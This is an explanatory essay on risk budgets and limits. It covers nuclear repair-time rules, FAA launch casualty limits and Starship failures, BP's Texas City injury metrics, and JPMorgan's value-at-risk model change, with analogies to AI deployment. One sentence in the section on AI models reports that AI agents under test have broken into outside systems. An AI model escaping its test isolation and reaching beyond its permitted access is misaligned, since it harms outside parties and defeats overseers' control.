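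Compensating measures start long before the allowed repair time ends. The plant might postpone other risky work, speed up the repair or put the rest of its equipment into a safer arrangement. If the accident probability rises by 1 in 1,000 per year, the plant reaches the one-tenth level after about nine hours. If it rises by 1 in 10,000 per year, that takes 3.7 days. NRC staff noticed that an early draft would have let a plant with a 30-day repair take no compensating measures for the first three days. Under the accepted rule, a plant that expects planned work to cross the one-tenth level must start the measures at the earliest appropriate time.

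The nuclear rule is better designed in this respect than a plain release freeze, because a plant's operators know on the first day when the budget will run out and have to act on that forecast. Google's example policy stops releases only after the budget is used up.

### When something else breaks

A calculated repair time is valid only while the rest of the plant stays the same. Suppose a plant is ten days into a repair that raises the yearly probability of an accident by 1 in 10,000. It has used about 27% of the limit. If a pump then fails and the increase becomes 5 in 10,000, the remaining 73% will last only 5.3 more days, so the repair time ends on day 15 instead of day 30.

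The plant must finish this new calculation within 12 hours, or sooner if the equipment's fixed repair time is shorter. For planned changes, it must do so beforehand. If the new repair time has already passed, the operators must start shutting down. In an example from the NRC, they have 6 hours to stop the reactor and 36 hours to bring it to a cold shutdown.

EPRI's draft closes some loopholes that would give a plant more repair time. A plant may revise its repair time as often as conditions change, but it can't restart the clock until it has dealt with all the overdue equipment. It also can't assume in its calculation that the crew will finish the repair in time to help in an accident. It may take credit for a compensating measure only if the measure is in the model and the staff have a written procedure for it.

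Several repairs can each stay within the limit for a single repair and together exceed the yearly limit. If a plant does three extended repairs in two years and each adds 8 in 1,000,000 to the probability of an accident, the average is 12 in 1,000,000 per year, and the yearly limit is 10. The plant has to check this total at least every 24 months. Exceeding the yearly limit doesn't shut the reactor down, but the plant must take corrective action to bring its future risk back within it. The consequence of exceeding a limit is therefore strict for a single repair and fairly lenient for the total. Google's budget works the other way round, because exceeding the total stops releases.

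A plant cannot use a calculation to extend the repair time if *all* the equipment for a safety function is out of service. In November 2016 the NRC suspended approvals under an earlier version of the rule, mainly because that version covered cases in which every redundant part of a system had failed. The 2018 version excludes those cases.

The limits are part of the plant's license, so its managers can't waive them to meet a deadline. A company that needs more time has to ask the NRC, which can amend the license or, in urgent cases, agree not to enforce the limit for a short period. These limits are much stronger than those at a web company, where the people who set the limits also want to launch.

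### What a plant needs before it can use the rule

Nuclear plants can budget probability partly because they change slowly. The risk model has to match the plant as built and operated. Under EPRI's draft, plants would update the model at least every two refueling cycles, and immediately if a change to the plant would significantly affect the calculated times. A plant that replaces a few pumps can manage this, but a web service that releases new code every day would need a new risk model every day.

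The models also rest on decades of experience with the same kinds of parts. Nobody has seen many meltdowns, but plants have started emergency generators many thousands of times, so engineers can check a figure like 1 failure in 50. A plant uses its own records too, so a badly maintained generator should shorten its repair times. For shared causes, which are rarer, the NRC keeps a database of events in which several components failed together. (Frontier AI developers have no such records for their models, so their risk estimates depend far more on judgment.)

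Other engineers from the industry then review the model against a common standard, and the plant must resolve the problems they find. The NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* explains that commission staff then don't need to examine the basic model in depth and can concentrate on key assumptions and the reviewers' concerns. This saves a great deal of work, but it may let through errors that the industry's reviewers would make too.

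A plant also needs the NRC's permission before it calculates risk with a method the NRC hasn't already approved. Without this condition, a plant could get more repair time by changing its risk model.

The regulator is therefore essential, and the NRC is now cutting back some of its oversight. In 2025 it began telling inspectors to do the minimum number of checks under each procedure instead of a somewhat higher number, according to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The NRC has since eliminated five inspection procedures and moved their most safety-relevant parts into others. It based these cuts on a review of years of inspection findings and plant performance, and the checks it removed may well have rarely found anything. But the cuts also give inspectors fewer chances to notice that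 a plant no longer matches its model.

The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in 2026, would also give companies more freedom in evaluating changes to their plants. They could use risk calculations to show that a change needs no prior approval, and adopt some new methods of analysis without the NRC's review if they had an acceptable program for checking them. The proposal would rely more on companies' own calculations while inspectors check less, though it isn't specifically about repair times.

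### What the model leaves out

The main objection to probabilistic risk assessment is that it adds up only the accidents included in the model, so any accident left out counts as zero. A long list of accident sequences and a precise total can make this easy to forget.

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off grid power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The emergency generators started as they should. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 meters high flooded the site and disabled all but one of them, and three reactor cores melted. Because one tsunami could disable nearly all the generators, multiplying their individual failure rates would have greatly underestimated the chance of losing them together.

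In the invented example above, the plant had a core damage frequency of 1 in 200,000 per year from power cuts. If it also stood on a coast where a wave high enough to flood both generators and cause a meltdown came once in 1,000 years, the wave would be 200 times as likely as power cuts to damage the core. A model that left out the wave would miss nearly all of the risk, even if it described every valve and battery correctly.

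The plant's owner, TEPCO, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of more than 15 meters was possible, but it had not acted on the result. A risk assessment can omit a hazard because nobody imagined it, or because people judged it too unlikely or too uncertain to include. More imagination would not have helped much in the second case. The NRC's 2026 proposal, which follows a presidential order that safety assessments "focus on credible, realistic risks," includes numerical thresholds for deciding how thoroughly a company must assess each possible accident. That could be a sensible use of engineers' time, but before 2011 many people would probably have considered a 14-meter wave neither credible nor realistic.

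The accident record is a rough check on the models. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year), and five cores have melted in major accidents: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one melted core per 4,000 reactor-years. Some counts are higher because they include partial melts in small early reactors.

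At the NRC's guideline of 1 in 10,000 per year, one would expect two melted cores in that time, with about a 5% chance of five or more. But the three meltdowns at Fukushima had a common cause. Counting them as one accident reduces the total from five to three, and three or more would happen about a third of the time, so the record is hardly surprising. A frequency of 1 in 100,000, which newer designs are supposed to beat, is much harder to reconcile with the record, because the chance of three or more accidents would be about 1 in 900.

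The physicist Suvrat Raju made a more careful comparison in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (2016), using Bayesian methods, which update a prior estimate in light of the evidence. He concluded that the record rules out the industry's predictions with very high confidence, even under reasonable assumptions about how safety standards have changed over time and differ between regions.

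Defenders of the models can reply that no US plant uses Chernobyl's design, and that plants have improved after every accident. The US has had one major core melt in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, compared with the 0.5 expected at the NRC's guideline rate. One accident is too few to settle the matter. The record gives good reason to distrust very low figures, but not to abandon the method.

The budget for repairs is even harder to test. If 65 reactors each used the full yearly allowance of 1 in 100,000, there would be one additional meltdown about every 1,500 years on average. If the true risk were ten times the calculated risk, there would be one about every 150 years. The NRC can't wait that long to compare the calculated risk with actual meltdowns, so it has to check the parts of the calculation instead.

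Nuclear engineers have long known about the completeness problem, and they don't base decisions on the calculation alone. The commission's guides call decisions "risk-informed" and set four conditions besides the requirement that any increase in risk be small. The plant must comply with existing regulations, keep adequate safety margins, monitor the results and preserve defense in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection. The ban on extending repair time when a whole safety function is lost follows from this last condition, and it applies even if the calculated risk is almost zero.

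The NRC also points out that the allowed repair time depends on the difference between the plant's risk with the equipment out for repair and its risk with the equipment in service, and that most uncertainties affect both risks about equally. A wave that floods both generators would destroy the core whether or not one of them was out for repair. Leaving the wave out of the calculation makes the estimate of the plant's total risk far too low but has little effect on the allowed repair time.

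This answers part of the objection well, but it fails when the equipment out for repair is what would have helped. At Fukushima, one air-cooled generator at reactor 6 survived the flood and kept power going to reactors 5 and 6. Suppose a crew had removed it for repair, and the modeled increase in the chance of a meltdown was 1 in 10,000 per year. Suppose also that the model omitted a once-in-1,000-years flood that would cause a meltdown without this generator. The true increase would then have been 11 times as large, and thirty days of repair would have added about 9 in 100,000 to the chance of a meltdown, nine times the limit.

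The 30-day backstop limits how far such an error can grow. EPRI chose 30 days because some fixed repair times were already that long and many plants need up to a month for complex repairs. It did not calculate the figure from risk, and called it a conservative administrative limit. Because the limit doesn't come from the model, it still works when the model is wrong. It can't guarantee that the plant stays within its budget, as the flood example shows, but without it, a plant whose model showed no added risk could run the reactor without its spare generator forever.

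After Fukushima, the NRC also ordered US plants to be able to keep their reactors cool if they lost all normal and emergency AC power. The plants bought portable pumps and generators, which crews can connect without first working out what caused the blackout.

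## Rocket tests under a limit on risk to the public

Engineers can calculate a nuclear plant's accident risk partly because the plant rarely changes. SpaceX, by contrast, has kept redesigning its Starship rocket since the first full test flight in April 2023, and many of the rockets have exploded. Federal rules allow this because they limit the danger to the public, so a company may launch a rocket that will probably blow up as long as the explosion is very unlikely to hurt anyone.

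The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches in the United States. *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), sets its limits for a single launch. A casualty is a death or serious injury.

| What the operator calculates | Limit for each launch |
|---|---|
| Expected casualties among the public, except people in aircraft and workers at neighboring launch operations | 1 in 10,000 |
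| Expected casualties among those neighboring workers | 2 in 10,000 |
| Chance that any one member of the public becomes a casualty | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Chance that any one neighboring worker does | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance that dangerous debris hits an aircraft | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Chance of disabling a critical asset, such as one needed for national security | 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 10,000 for a critical payload |
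| Expected casualties if a foreseeable failure does happen | 1 in 1,000, unless the operator can abort the flight or has shown that the rocket is reliable enough |

A return from orbit has its own risk allowance, with the same limits for people and aircraft as a launch. The FAA separated the two allowances in 2016 and called each a "risk budget." Unlike Google's error budget, a risk budget doesn't run out over a series of launches, because every launch gets a new one.

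### Calculating expected casualties

Expected casualties are an average. If the figure for a launch is 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 identical launches would kill or seriously injure one person on average. Engineers consider each way the rocket could fail at each point in its flight and work out where the pieces would land. In simplified form, for one failure:

expected casualties = chance of the failure × people per square kilometer × area in which debris would hurt someone

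Suppose a rocket has a 1 in 2 chance of exploding over a remote stretch of ocean, where ships carry an average of one person per 100 square kilometers. Its debris would hurt anyone in a total area of 2,000 square meters, or 0.002 square kilometers.

expected casualties = 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.002 = 1 in 100,000

That is a tenth of the limit, although the rocket fails half the time. Over a town with 1,000 people per square kilometer, the same calculation gives one expected casualty, 10,000 times the limit. A full calculation adds up the expected casualties from many such failures, including those from blast and toxic gas.

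Even if the rocket were certain to explode, the ocean figure would only double. The engineers therefore don't need to know much about the rocket's reliability, which nobody knows before the first flights. Nuclear engineers using probabilistic risk assessment, by contrast, have to get a very small probability roughly right.

### The separate limit on severity

Now suppose the rocket passes over the town, but the chance of it exploding there is only 1 in 50,000. The expected casualties are 0.00002 × 1,000 × 0.002, or 4 in 100,000, which is within the collective limit. But an explosion would hurt two people on average. That is 2,000 times the figure in the last row of the table, which leaves out the probability of failure.

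The operator can still fly if it has a way to abort the flight, usually by destroying the rocket. It must then set limits on the rocket's path that keep expected casualties at or below 1 in 100 for any foreseeable failure that sends the rocket off course. Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026) explains that some applicants calculated this separately for aborted flights and for those that strayed without an abort, while others made only one calculation. The FAA has proposed a single average of both outcomes, which would be simpler but could let a mild outcome offset a severe one.

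The exception for reliable rockets weakens the severity limit because it makes the probability of failure matter again. If the FAA agrees, an operator with a good enough record may fly where a failure would exceed the 1 in 1,000 limit. Without some such exception, though, rockets that nobody can abort could hardly fly over land.

### A hundred launches a year

A company that launches 100 times a year and uses its full allowance each time would cause 100 × 1/10,000 = 0.01 expected casualties a year, or one per century on average. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has talked of as many as 10,000 Starship launches a year by 2030. Those launches could all comply with the same limit and together cause one expected casualty a year. If all the rockets also returned from orbit, the separate allowance for reentry would raise that to two.

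Only a limit on the number of launches would cap the total expected casualties in a year. The FAA sets such a limit for Starship's Texas site, but in May 2025 it raised the limit from five launches a year to 25. The per-launch limit on expected casualties did not change, so the maximum for the site rose from 0.0005 to 0.0025 a year. Both figures are very small, and most launches probably stay below the per-launch limit.

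The FAA did have a yearly limit of 6,412 planes flying through the outer parts of the zones where debris might fall. At that number, the agency had 95% confidence that there would be no fatal accident in 80 years, a risk of about 1 in 10 million for each plane (Head, 2026, *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris*). The FAA removed the limit in June 2026, four days before SpaceX listed its shares. Planes still have to stay out of the most dangerous parts of the zones. But if ten times as many flew through the outer parts at the same risk per plane, the chance of a fatal accident within 80 years would rise from 5% to about 40%.

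A rolling yearly limit was the closest thing in these rules to an error budget. The FAA dropped it as launches became frequent enough that it would have started to restrict them.

### Starship's explosions

After a serious failure, the FAA normally requires an investigation before the rocket may fly again, even if nobody was hurt. The company runs the investigation, while the FAA oversees it and has to approve the final report. According to Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026), the nine possible triggers include debris outside the expected area, a malfunction in a safety-critical system and not completing the flight as planned. In this respect the rule is more proactive than Google's example policy, which requires nothing after a near miss that leaves users unaffected.

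The table shows the main failures and what came next.

| Flight | What happened | What the FAA required | Days until the next flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, April 20, 2023 | The engines wrecked the launch pad, and the rocket exploded after four minutes | 63 corrective actions | 212 |
| 2, November 18, 2023 | Both stages exploded | 17 corrective actions | 117 |
| 3, March 14, 2024 | The upper stage broke up on reentry | An investigation | 84 |
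| 7, January 16, 2025 | The upper stage exploded over the Caribbean | 11 corrective actions | 49 |
| 8, March 6, 2025 | The upper stage exploded over the same region | Corrective actions and a larger area closed to aircraft | 82 |
| 9, May 27, 2025 | The booster exploded over the Gulf of Mexico, and the upper stage broke up over the Indian Ocean | An investigation | 91 |
| 12, May 22, 2026 | The booster's engines failed to relight properly, and it hit the Gulf hard | An investigation | 52 until the FAA cleared the next flight |

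On the first flight, the safety system for destroying the rocket took nearly a minute to do so, much longer than expected (Fortune, 2023). The FAA (2023) therefore included more testing of that system in its list of corrective actions, along with a stronger launch pad and changes to stop leaks and fires.

Flight 7 affected people outside SpaceX the most. Debris rained down over parts of the Caribbean for about 50 minutes. Residents of the Turks and Caicos Islands found pieces on beaches and roads, and a car was damaged. Nobody was hurt. Air traffic controllers closed the airspace for 86 minutes. In *We're Too Close to the Debris*, Vogell, Philip and Waldron (2026) identified 21 planes that appeared to turn suddenly to avoid the danger zone.

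Some planes didn't have enough fuel to wait. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation republished by To Vima, three aircraft carrying about 450 people flew through the closed area and landed safely. Two others came so close together that a controller had to intervene. SpaceX didn't immediately report the explosion on the official hotline, and controllers in Miami first heard about it from pilots who could see the debris. The emergency zones applied only in US airspace with radar coverage. SpaceX called the article misleading and said it had put no aircraft at risk.

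The FAA closed the gap in the zones before Flight 8, and when that rocket exploded too, no planes reported fuel emergencies. For Flight 9, the FAA closed much more airspace in advance and scheduled the launch outside peak hours. By Flight 12, SpaceX was using a more southerly route so debris would be more likely to fall into open water.

Starship first reached orbit on Flight 14, on September 28, 2026. After the booster came down in the Gulf, SpaceX set off the booster's destruct system to show that it worked (David, *SpaceX Report*, 2026). Flight 15 launched on November 13. The booster was lost, but the upper stage returned from orbit and the launch tower caught it, a first for SpaceX (PBS News, *SpaceX's Starship returns from orbit and is captured by launch pad arms*, 2026).

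The lack of injuries is reassuring, but it is weak evidence that SpaceX stayed within the limit. If every flight had carried 100 times the permitted risk to the public, the expected casualties over 15 flights would have been only 0.15, and there would have been about an 86% chance that nobody got hurt.

### Too slow or too lenient?

Space companies and some lawmakers complain that FAA reviews take too long. When the agency proposed $633,000 in fines over two earlier SpaceX launches, Musk accused it of "lawfare" and threatened to sue. The Trump administration has taken the companies' side. In October 2026 the Transportation Department announced five proposed rules to speed up licensing. The three changes the FAA proposed in November would also make it easier to show compliance with the severity limit.

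Starship's record gives this complaint only limited support. After Flight 1, the FAA took 141 days to close the investigation and SpaceX didn't fly for another 71, but the company was also repairing its pad and making more than a thousand changes to the rocket. The longest gap, about 221 days, came after Flight 11 in October 2025, which stayed on course and led to no investigation. SpaceX was preparing a new version of the rocket during that time. The company launched five times in 2025, though it had permission for 25 launches.

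Critics on the other side point to Flight 8. The FAA allowed it while the Flight 7 investigation was still open, a break with its usual practice, according to FLYING's *As SpaceX Continues Starship Investigation, FAA Authorizes Return to Flight*. The agency had checked that SpaceX carried out all 11 corrective actions, but the upper stage was lost at a similar point to Flight 7's. The FAA then cleared Flight 9 before closing the Flight 8 investigation. British officials asked for a different launch site or route to protect the islands, and the main US pilots' union questioned whether controllers could clear the airspace in time.

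Musk also had a conflict of interest. ProPublica reported that he was advising the president and leading an effort to shrink the federal workforce while the FAA was making decisions about his rockets. He said he would recuse himself from any conflict. In August 2025 the FAA suspended a panel that was studying the danger to aircraft. The agency said that most of the panel's recommendations were already being implemented and that it needed to consult more experts.

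The charge of leniency seems the stronger one for aircraft. The public also can't check much of this. Vogell and Philip (2026) obtained SpaceX's report on Flight 7 for *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship*. The report showed that the company had used tourists' videos to track the debris, but the FAA withheld the information on where the debris fell.

### Which conditions hold for an AI model

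SpaceX can test this way because it can launch over water, have the authorities clear ships and planes from the area, and destroy any rocket that goes off course before the rocket reaches a city. When a rocket explodes, the largest loss by far is usually the rocket itself. SpaceX bears that loss, so it has a strong reason to fix the fault, even if it cares less about a delayed flight to Puerto Rico.

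A model that a company tests on its own computers can meet most of these conditions. The company can switch it off, disconnect it from the internet and limit who uses it. If the model turns out to be unusable, the company has wasted its own money. But the isolation has to work, and AI agents under test have already broken into outside systems. Also, if a test caused a disaster, people outside the company would bear most of the loss.

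Once the company offers the model to customers through its own servers, it can still withdraw the model, but it can't keep people away from it, because customers are meant to use it. Harm may also take longer to notice than a rocket explosion. A user could get the model's help with a crime months before anyone traced the crime to the model, and the victims would bear most of the loss.

A company can no longer shut down every copy of its model if someone steals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the company publishes them. It doesn't know how many copies there are or what people are doing with them, and a safer version next month won't replace them.

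The calculation of expected casualties is also hard to apply to AI. Engineers know roughly how far debris can travel and how many people live below, so they can work out an upper limit on the damage even for a rocket they don't understand well. Nobody has comparable estimates of how far the harm from an AI model's mistakes or misuse could spread, or how many people it could affect.

One launch rule has a fairly close counterpart in AI. An operator may rely on "physical containment" if it shows that the rocket doesn't have enough energy to carry any hazard beyond an area cleared of people. An AI developer can similarly argue that a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, whoever uses it. This is the idea behind a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards. The developer has to test for that ability before releasing the weights, since people can improve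 a copied model afterwards.

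## Measures that misled: BP's injury rates and JPMorgan's trading limits

The rules for reactor repairs and rocket launches limit the estimated risk of the harm itself, such as a meltdown or a casualty. Many organizations instead track something easier to measure. Managers at BP's Texas City refinery tracked how often workers got hurt, and managers at JPMorgan, the largest US bank, tracked an estimate of how much its traders might lose in a day. Both figures looked reassuring shortly before a disaster.

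### An overfilled tower

On March 23, 2005, operators at Texas City were restarting a 170-foot tower used to make gasoline. They pumped flammable liquid into it for over three hours without letting any out. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the liquid had reached 158 feet when the control system showed 7.9 feet, because the gauge covered only the bottom of the tower. The gauge also showed the level falling. A separate high-level alarm failed.

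The liquid spilled into a pipe at the top, and the pressure opened relief valves that led to an old vent stack. The liquid shot out of the stack like a geyser and formed a vapor cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 contractors and injured another 180 people. Those killed were in and around temporary trailers, the nearest of them 121 feet from the base of the stack. It was the worst U.S. industrial accident since 1990, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007).

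### "Best ever"

Eight months earlier, the refinery's managers had told a visiting BP executive that their injury rate was the "best ever." Before the explosion, the rate was a third of the industry average. It counts injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers per year, and most of these come from falls, cuts and similar accidents.

Suppose a refinery has 2,000 workers and 20 of them get hurt in an ordinary year, an injury rate of 1 per 100. If bad maintenance raises the yearly chance of an explosion from 1 in 100 to 1 in 20, the injury rate stays at 1 until an explosion happens. Better gloves and handrails could meanwhile lower the injury rate to 0.5.

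The injury rate also leaves out deaths. Three workers died at Texas City in 2004, and BP still raised the site's bonus scores. Cutting costs made up 50% of the bonus, and safety, measured only by the injury rate, made up 10%. A BP vice president told investigators that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but didn't because injury rates had improved.

BP had better information in its counts of leaks, which matter because a refinery fire usually starts when something flammable gets out of a pipe or tank. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former Secretary of State James Baker and including Nancy Leveson, found that leaks at Texas City had risen from 399 in 2002 to 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004. BP had told a committee of its board in 2003 that it would monitor leaks, but it omitted them from its next annual report to the committee.

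The refinery also tracked whether staff completed the tasks arising from safety reviews and accident investigations. The target was 90%, and staff completed 95% in 2002 but 79% in 2004. The manager responsible said the figure had been falling since BP took it out of the bonus formula in 2003. This is only one before-and-after comparison, at a refinery also under pressure to cut costs, but it fits the general pattern that people focus on what they are paid for.

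Many people at the refinery knew it was dangerous. Consultants who surveyed the staff a few months before the explosion had never seen such intense worry about a catastrophe among those working closest to the equipment. Workers thought managers were "too worried about seat belts." The refinery's own safety plan, dated eight days before the explosion, warned that the site would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months.

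After three serious incidents at its plant in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000, BP acknowledged that injury figures could give a false sense of security about major accidents. It went on using them anyway, as did much of the industry. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, was a much less useful outside check because it also relied heavily on injury rates to decide which sites to inspect. From 1995 until the explosion, its federal inspectors carried out no planned inspections of the most thorough kind at any oil refinery.

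### Do small accidents predict large ones?

BP's mistake was based on a respectable theory. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, estimated that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents with no injury. Safety managers drew this as a triangle and concluded that reducing the small accidents at the bottom would also reduce the large ones at the top.

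Some good evidence supports this idea. Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore tested it in 2018 with records from more than 25,000 US mines, and found that mines with more minor injuries were more likely to have a death later. But Antti Saloniemi and Hanna Oksanen found in 1998 that deaths in Finnish construction were less common when reported accidents were more common. People who report small accidents may also fix their causes. Or changes in reporting may have hidden the true number of small accidents, since it is much easier to leave out a cut hand than a death.

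The oil and chemical industries provide the clearest evidence against using injuries to predict explosions. After an explosion at a Phillips chemical plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people in 1989, OSHA noted that the petrochemical industry had fewer injuries than the rest of manufacturing. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel doubts that even past explosions and fires help much in predicting future ones, because they are rare and often have unrelated causes.

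Small accidents, like the small failures in an error budget, help in judging the risk of large ones only if the two share causes. If people often trip and fall in a mine, somebody will probably fall to their death eventually. But safety glasses prevent eye injuries without making a tower any less likely to overflow.

Past overfilling of a tower is a much better warning of future overfilling than an injury rate is. In the five years before the Texas City explosion, the liquid rose above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of this tower's startups. In nearly half of them, it stayed there for more than an hour. The vent system had been involved in eight earlier incidents, and BP investigated only two of them as safety incidents. These small accidents pointed to the large one, but they didn't hurt anyone, so they had no effect on the injury rate.

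### Counting leaks and alarms

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended that the oil industry agree on measures designed for fires, explosions and leaks. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main US association, published Recommended Practice 754, a standard with four tiers. The examples in the last column apply the tiers loosely to Texas City.

| Tier | What a company counts | Example |
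|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaks with serious consequences, or very large ones | The explosion itself |
| 2 | Smaller leaks | A leaking pipe that causes a minor fire |
| 3 | Times when a process left its safe limits or a safety system had to act | Liquid rising too high in the tower |
| 4 | Failures to do the work that keeps a plant safe | Starting the tower before repairing its faulty gauge |

Tiers 1 and 2 are lagging indicators, which measure harm or loss of control that has already happened. Tier 3 covers events similar to near misses. Tier 4 measures are leading indicators, which show whether precautions against accidents are in place. Companies report Tiers 1 and 2 in a standard way so that outsiders can compare their results, while each plant chooses its Tier 3 and 4 measures to suit its own equipment.

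If the Texas City refinery had been counting Tier 3 events properly, it would have had a warning at most startups of the tower. BP had a program that should have recorded these events, but it wasn't fully working and missed the high liquid levels in the tower.

Leading indicators can also mislead. Between 2002 and 2004, the number of overdue equipment inspections at Texas City fell from 2,105 to 1,788, while leaks rose by 52%. BP's refinery at Cherry Point, in Washington State, reported no overdue inspections for 2002, but an audit that year found that 89 safety valves, 37 tanks and 81 pressure vessels were overdue.

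The standard also sets no point at which a plant must stop running. A plant can have more Tier 3 events every month, report them all correctly and keep running. An oil company could combine the tiers with something like an error budget, for example by requiring senior approval to restart a unit after three unexplained events in a year. Operators would then have a reason to leave events out of their reports, and underreporting is already a problem. According to the plan that predicted a death at Texas City, the site wasn't reporting all its incidents "in fear of consequences."

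By April 2025 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board had closed 25 of the 26 recommendations it made after the explosion, according to AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025). But the board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) also connects Texas City with a 2022 fire that killed two workers at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio. The Toledo refinery had reported 99 leaks in 2005, while none of BP's three other US refineries outside Texas City reported more than 17. The fire came 17 years later, so this is weak evidence that the leak count predicted it, but the count was a reason to look at Toledo first.

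### How much a bank might lose in a day

Banks have tried to measure the harm more directly. One such measure, value at risk, is the amount that losses on a set of investments should rarely exceed. A bank can estimate it by calculating how much its current investments would have gained or lost on each of the last 1,000 trading days. If they would have lost more than $20 million on exactly ten of those days, the bank's one-day value at risk is $20 million at 99% confidence.

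The bank can then tell its traders to keep this figure below a limit. They may buy and sell as they like until they reach it, much as developers may release new versions while they have error budget left. Unlike an error budget, the limit applies before anyone loses money.

Value at risk doesn't measure how large the losses would be on the ten worst days. Two portfolios can both have a value at risk of $20 million even if one would have lost $25 million on each of those days and the other would have lost $25 million on nine of them and $2 billion on the tenth.

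### A limit of $95 million

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits. Some of its London traders also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default on their debts. The bank described the portfolio as protection against a downturn. A US Senate subcommittee investigated what happened to the portfolio in 2012 and published *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* in March 2013. The bank's own task force had reported two months earlier.

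At the end of 2011, JPMorgan wanted the portfolio to tie up less capital. Selling the existing positions would have been expensive, so the traders bought other contracts that were supposed to offset them. The portfolio's net size tripled in three months, from $51 billion to $157 billion. One trader's positions were so large that competitors called him the London Whale.

The office had a value-at-risk limit of $95 million, at 95% confidence. In January 2012 it exceeded that limit, and for four days in a row this pushed the whole bank over its own limit of $125 million. Senior executives, including the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million.

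At the end of the month, the office switched to a new model for calculating value at risk, and its figure dropped overnight from $132 million to $66 million. The traders went from 39% over their limit to 31% under it without selling anything, and they kept buying.

On May 10 JPMorgan announced that the portfolio had lost about $2 billion and that it was going back to the old model. It also corrected the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. By the end of the year, the loss had reached about $6.2 billion.

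### The sum and the average

The new model ran on spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to another by hand. The bank's task force found an error in a formula that measured how much certain rates moved. It should have divided each change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 110:

correct change = (110 − 100) / 105 = 9.5%

calculated change = (110 − 100) / 210 = 4.8%

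The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the formula made every movement look half as large as it was. Smaller movements imply smaller losses, and therefore a lower value at risk. The task force thought the error had probably halved the measured volatility, but it couldn't say how much the error had contributed to the fall by half in value at risk, partly because it may not have affected every investment. The new model was meant to produce lower figures even without the error.

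### Why the bank changed the model

JPMorgan had reasons for a new model besides the limit. Work on it began in 2011, before the January breaches. The investment office believed that the old model exaggerated its risk, and upcoming capital rules required a better one. Banks need to be able to correct mistakes in their models.

The timing of the model change is still hard to defend. The traders pressed for quick approval, and the task force found signs that the reviewers had hurried and might have missed flaws as a result. The Senate report quotes an internal email in which an employee predicted that the new model would end the breaches. The model's developer worked for the office whose risk it measured and had never built a model of this kind before.

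The investment office also exceeded its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. In late February, a different measure indicated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, which was close to the actual loss. A senior risk manager in the office dismissed that estimate as "garbage." JPMorgan had several measures of the harm that mattered, but exceeding a limit usually led to a discussion, a temporary increase in the limit or a complaint about the measure.

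JPMorgan's problem was different from BP's. The injury rate at Texas City may have been accurate, but counting injuries more carefully wouldn't have revealed the danger, so BP needed to measure something else. JPMorgan was already measuring possible trading losses, which it needed to limit, and the old model gave a warning in January. The bank needed a rule about who could change the measure, and when.

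A simple rule would have been to convert the limit whenever the model changed. The new model gave half the old figure for the same investments, so the old $95 million limit was equivalent to $47.5 million under the new model, and the office would still have been 39% over. If the bank thought the old limit was too strict, someone could have argued openly for a higher one. The bank could also have run both models for several months and applied the stricter result.

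The Senate subcommittee recommended that regulators investigate any new model that substantially lowers a bank's measured risk. JPMorgan's main regulator had received notice of the January breaches and the new model but didn't question them at the time. Nuclear plants face a stricter rule and need permission before using an unapproved method to calculate their repair times. The same problem arises when AI developers change their own thresholds, such as Anthropic's conditions for training and releasing models. GitLab's higher time limit for slow pages is an example on a much smaller scale.

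### Counting the bad days

Bank regulators had long known that a bank might underestimate its value at risk, since a lower figure means it must hold less capital. In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, introduced a check called backtesting. The bank counts the days on which it lost more than its model's 99% figure. If the model is correct, losses should exceed that figure on 1% of days, or 2.5 times in 250 trading days, about a year.

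The more often this happens, the more capital the bank needs. Under the 1996 rules, it multiplied its average ten-day value at risk by a factor that depended on the count. The last column is based on an average of $100 million.

| Days over the forecast, out of 250 | Factor | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 3 | $300 million |
| 5 | 3.4 | $340 million |
| 7 | 3.65 | $365 million |
| 9 | 3.85 | $385 million |
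| 10 or more | 4 | $400 million |

Backtesting resembles an error budget for the model, but the consequence is a gradually rising capital requirement, not a halt. This weakens the incentive to choose a model that understates risk but doesn't remove it, because halving the measured risk saves the bank more capital than the highest factor adds. Under these rules, a bank in the last row would have needed $200 million in capital if its average had been $50 million, still less than the $300 million required with an accurate model. Regulators can also require the bank to fix its model, which is probably the more important threat.

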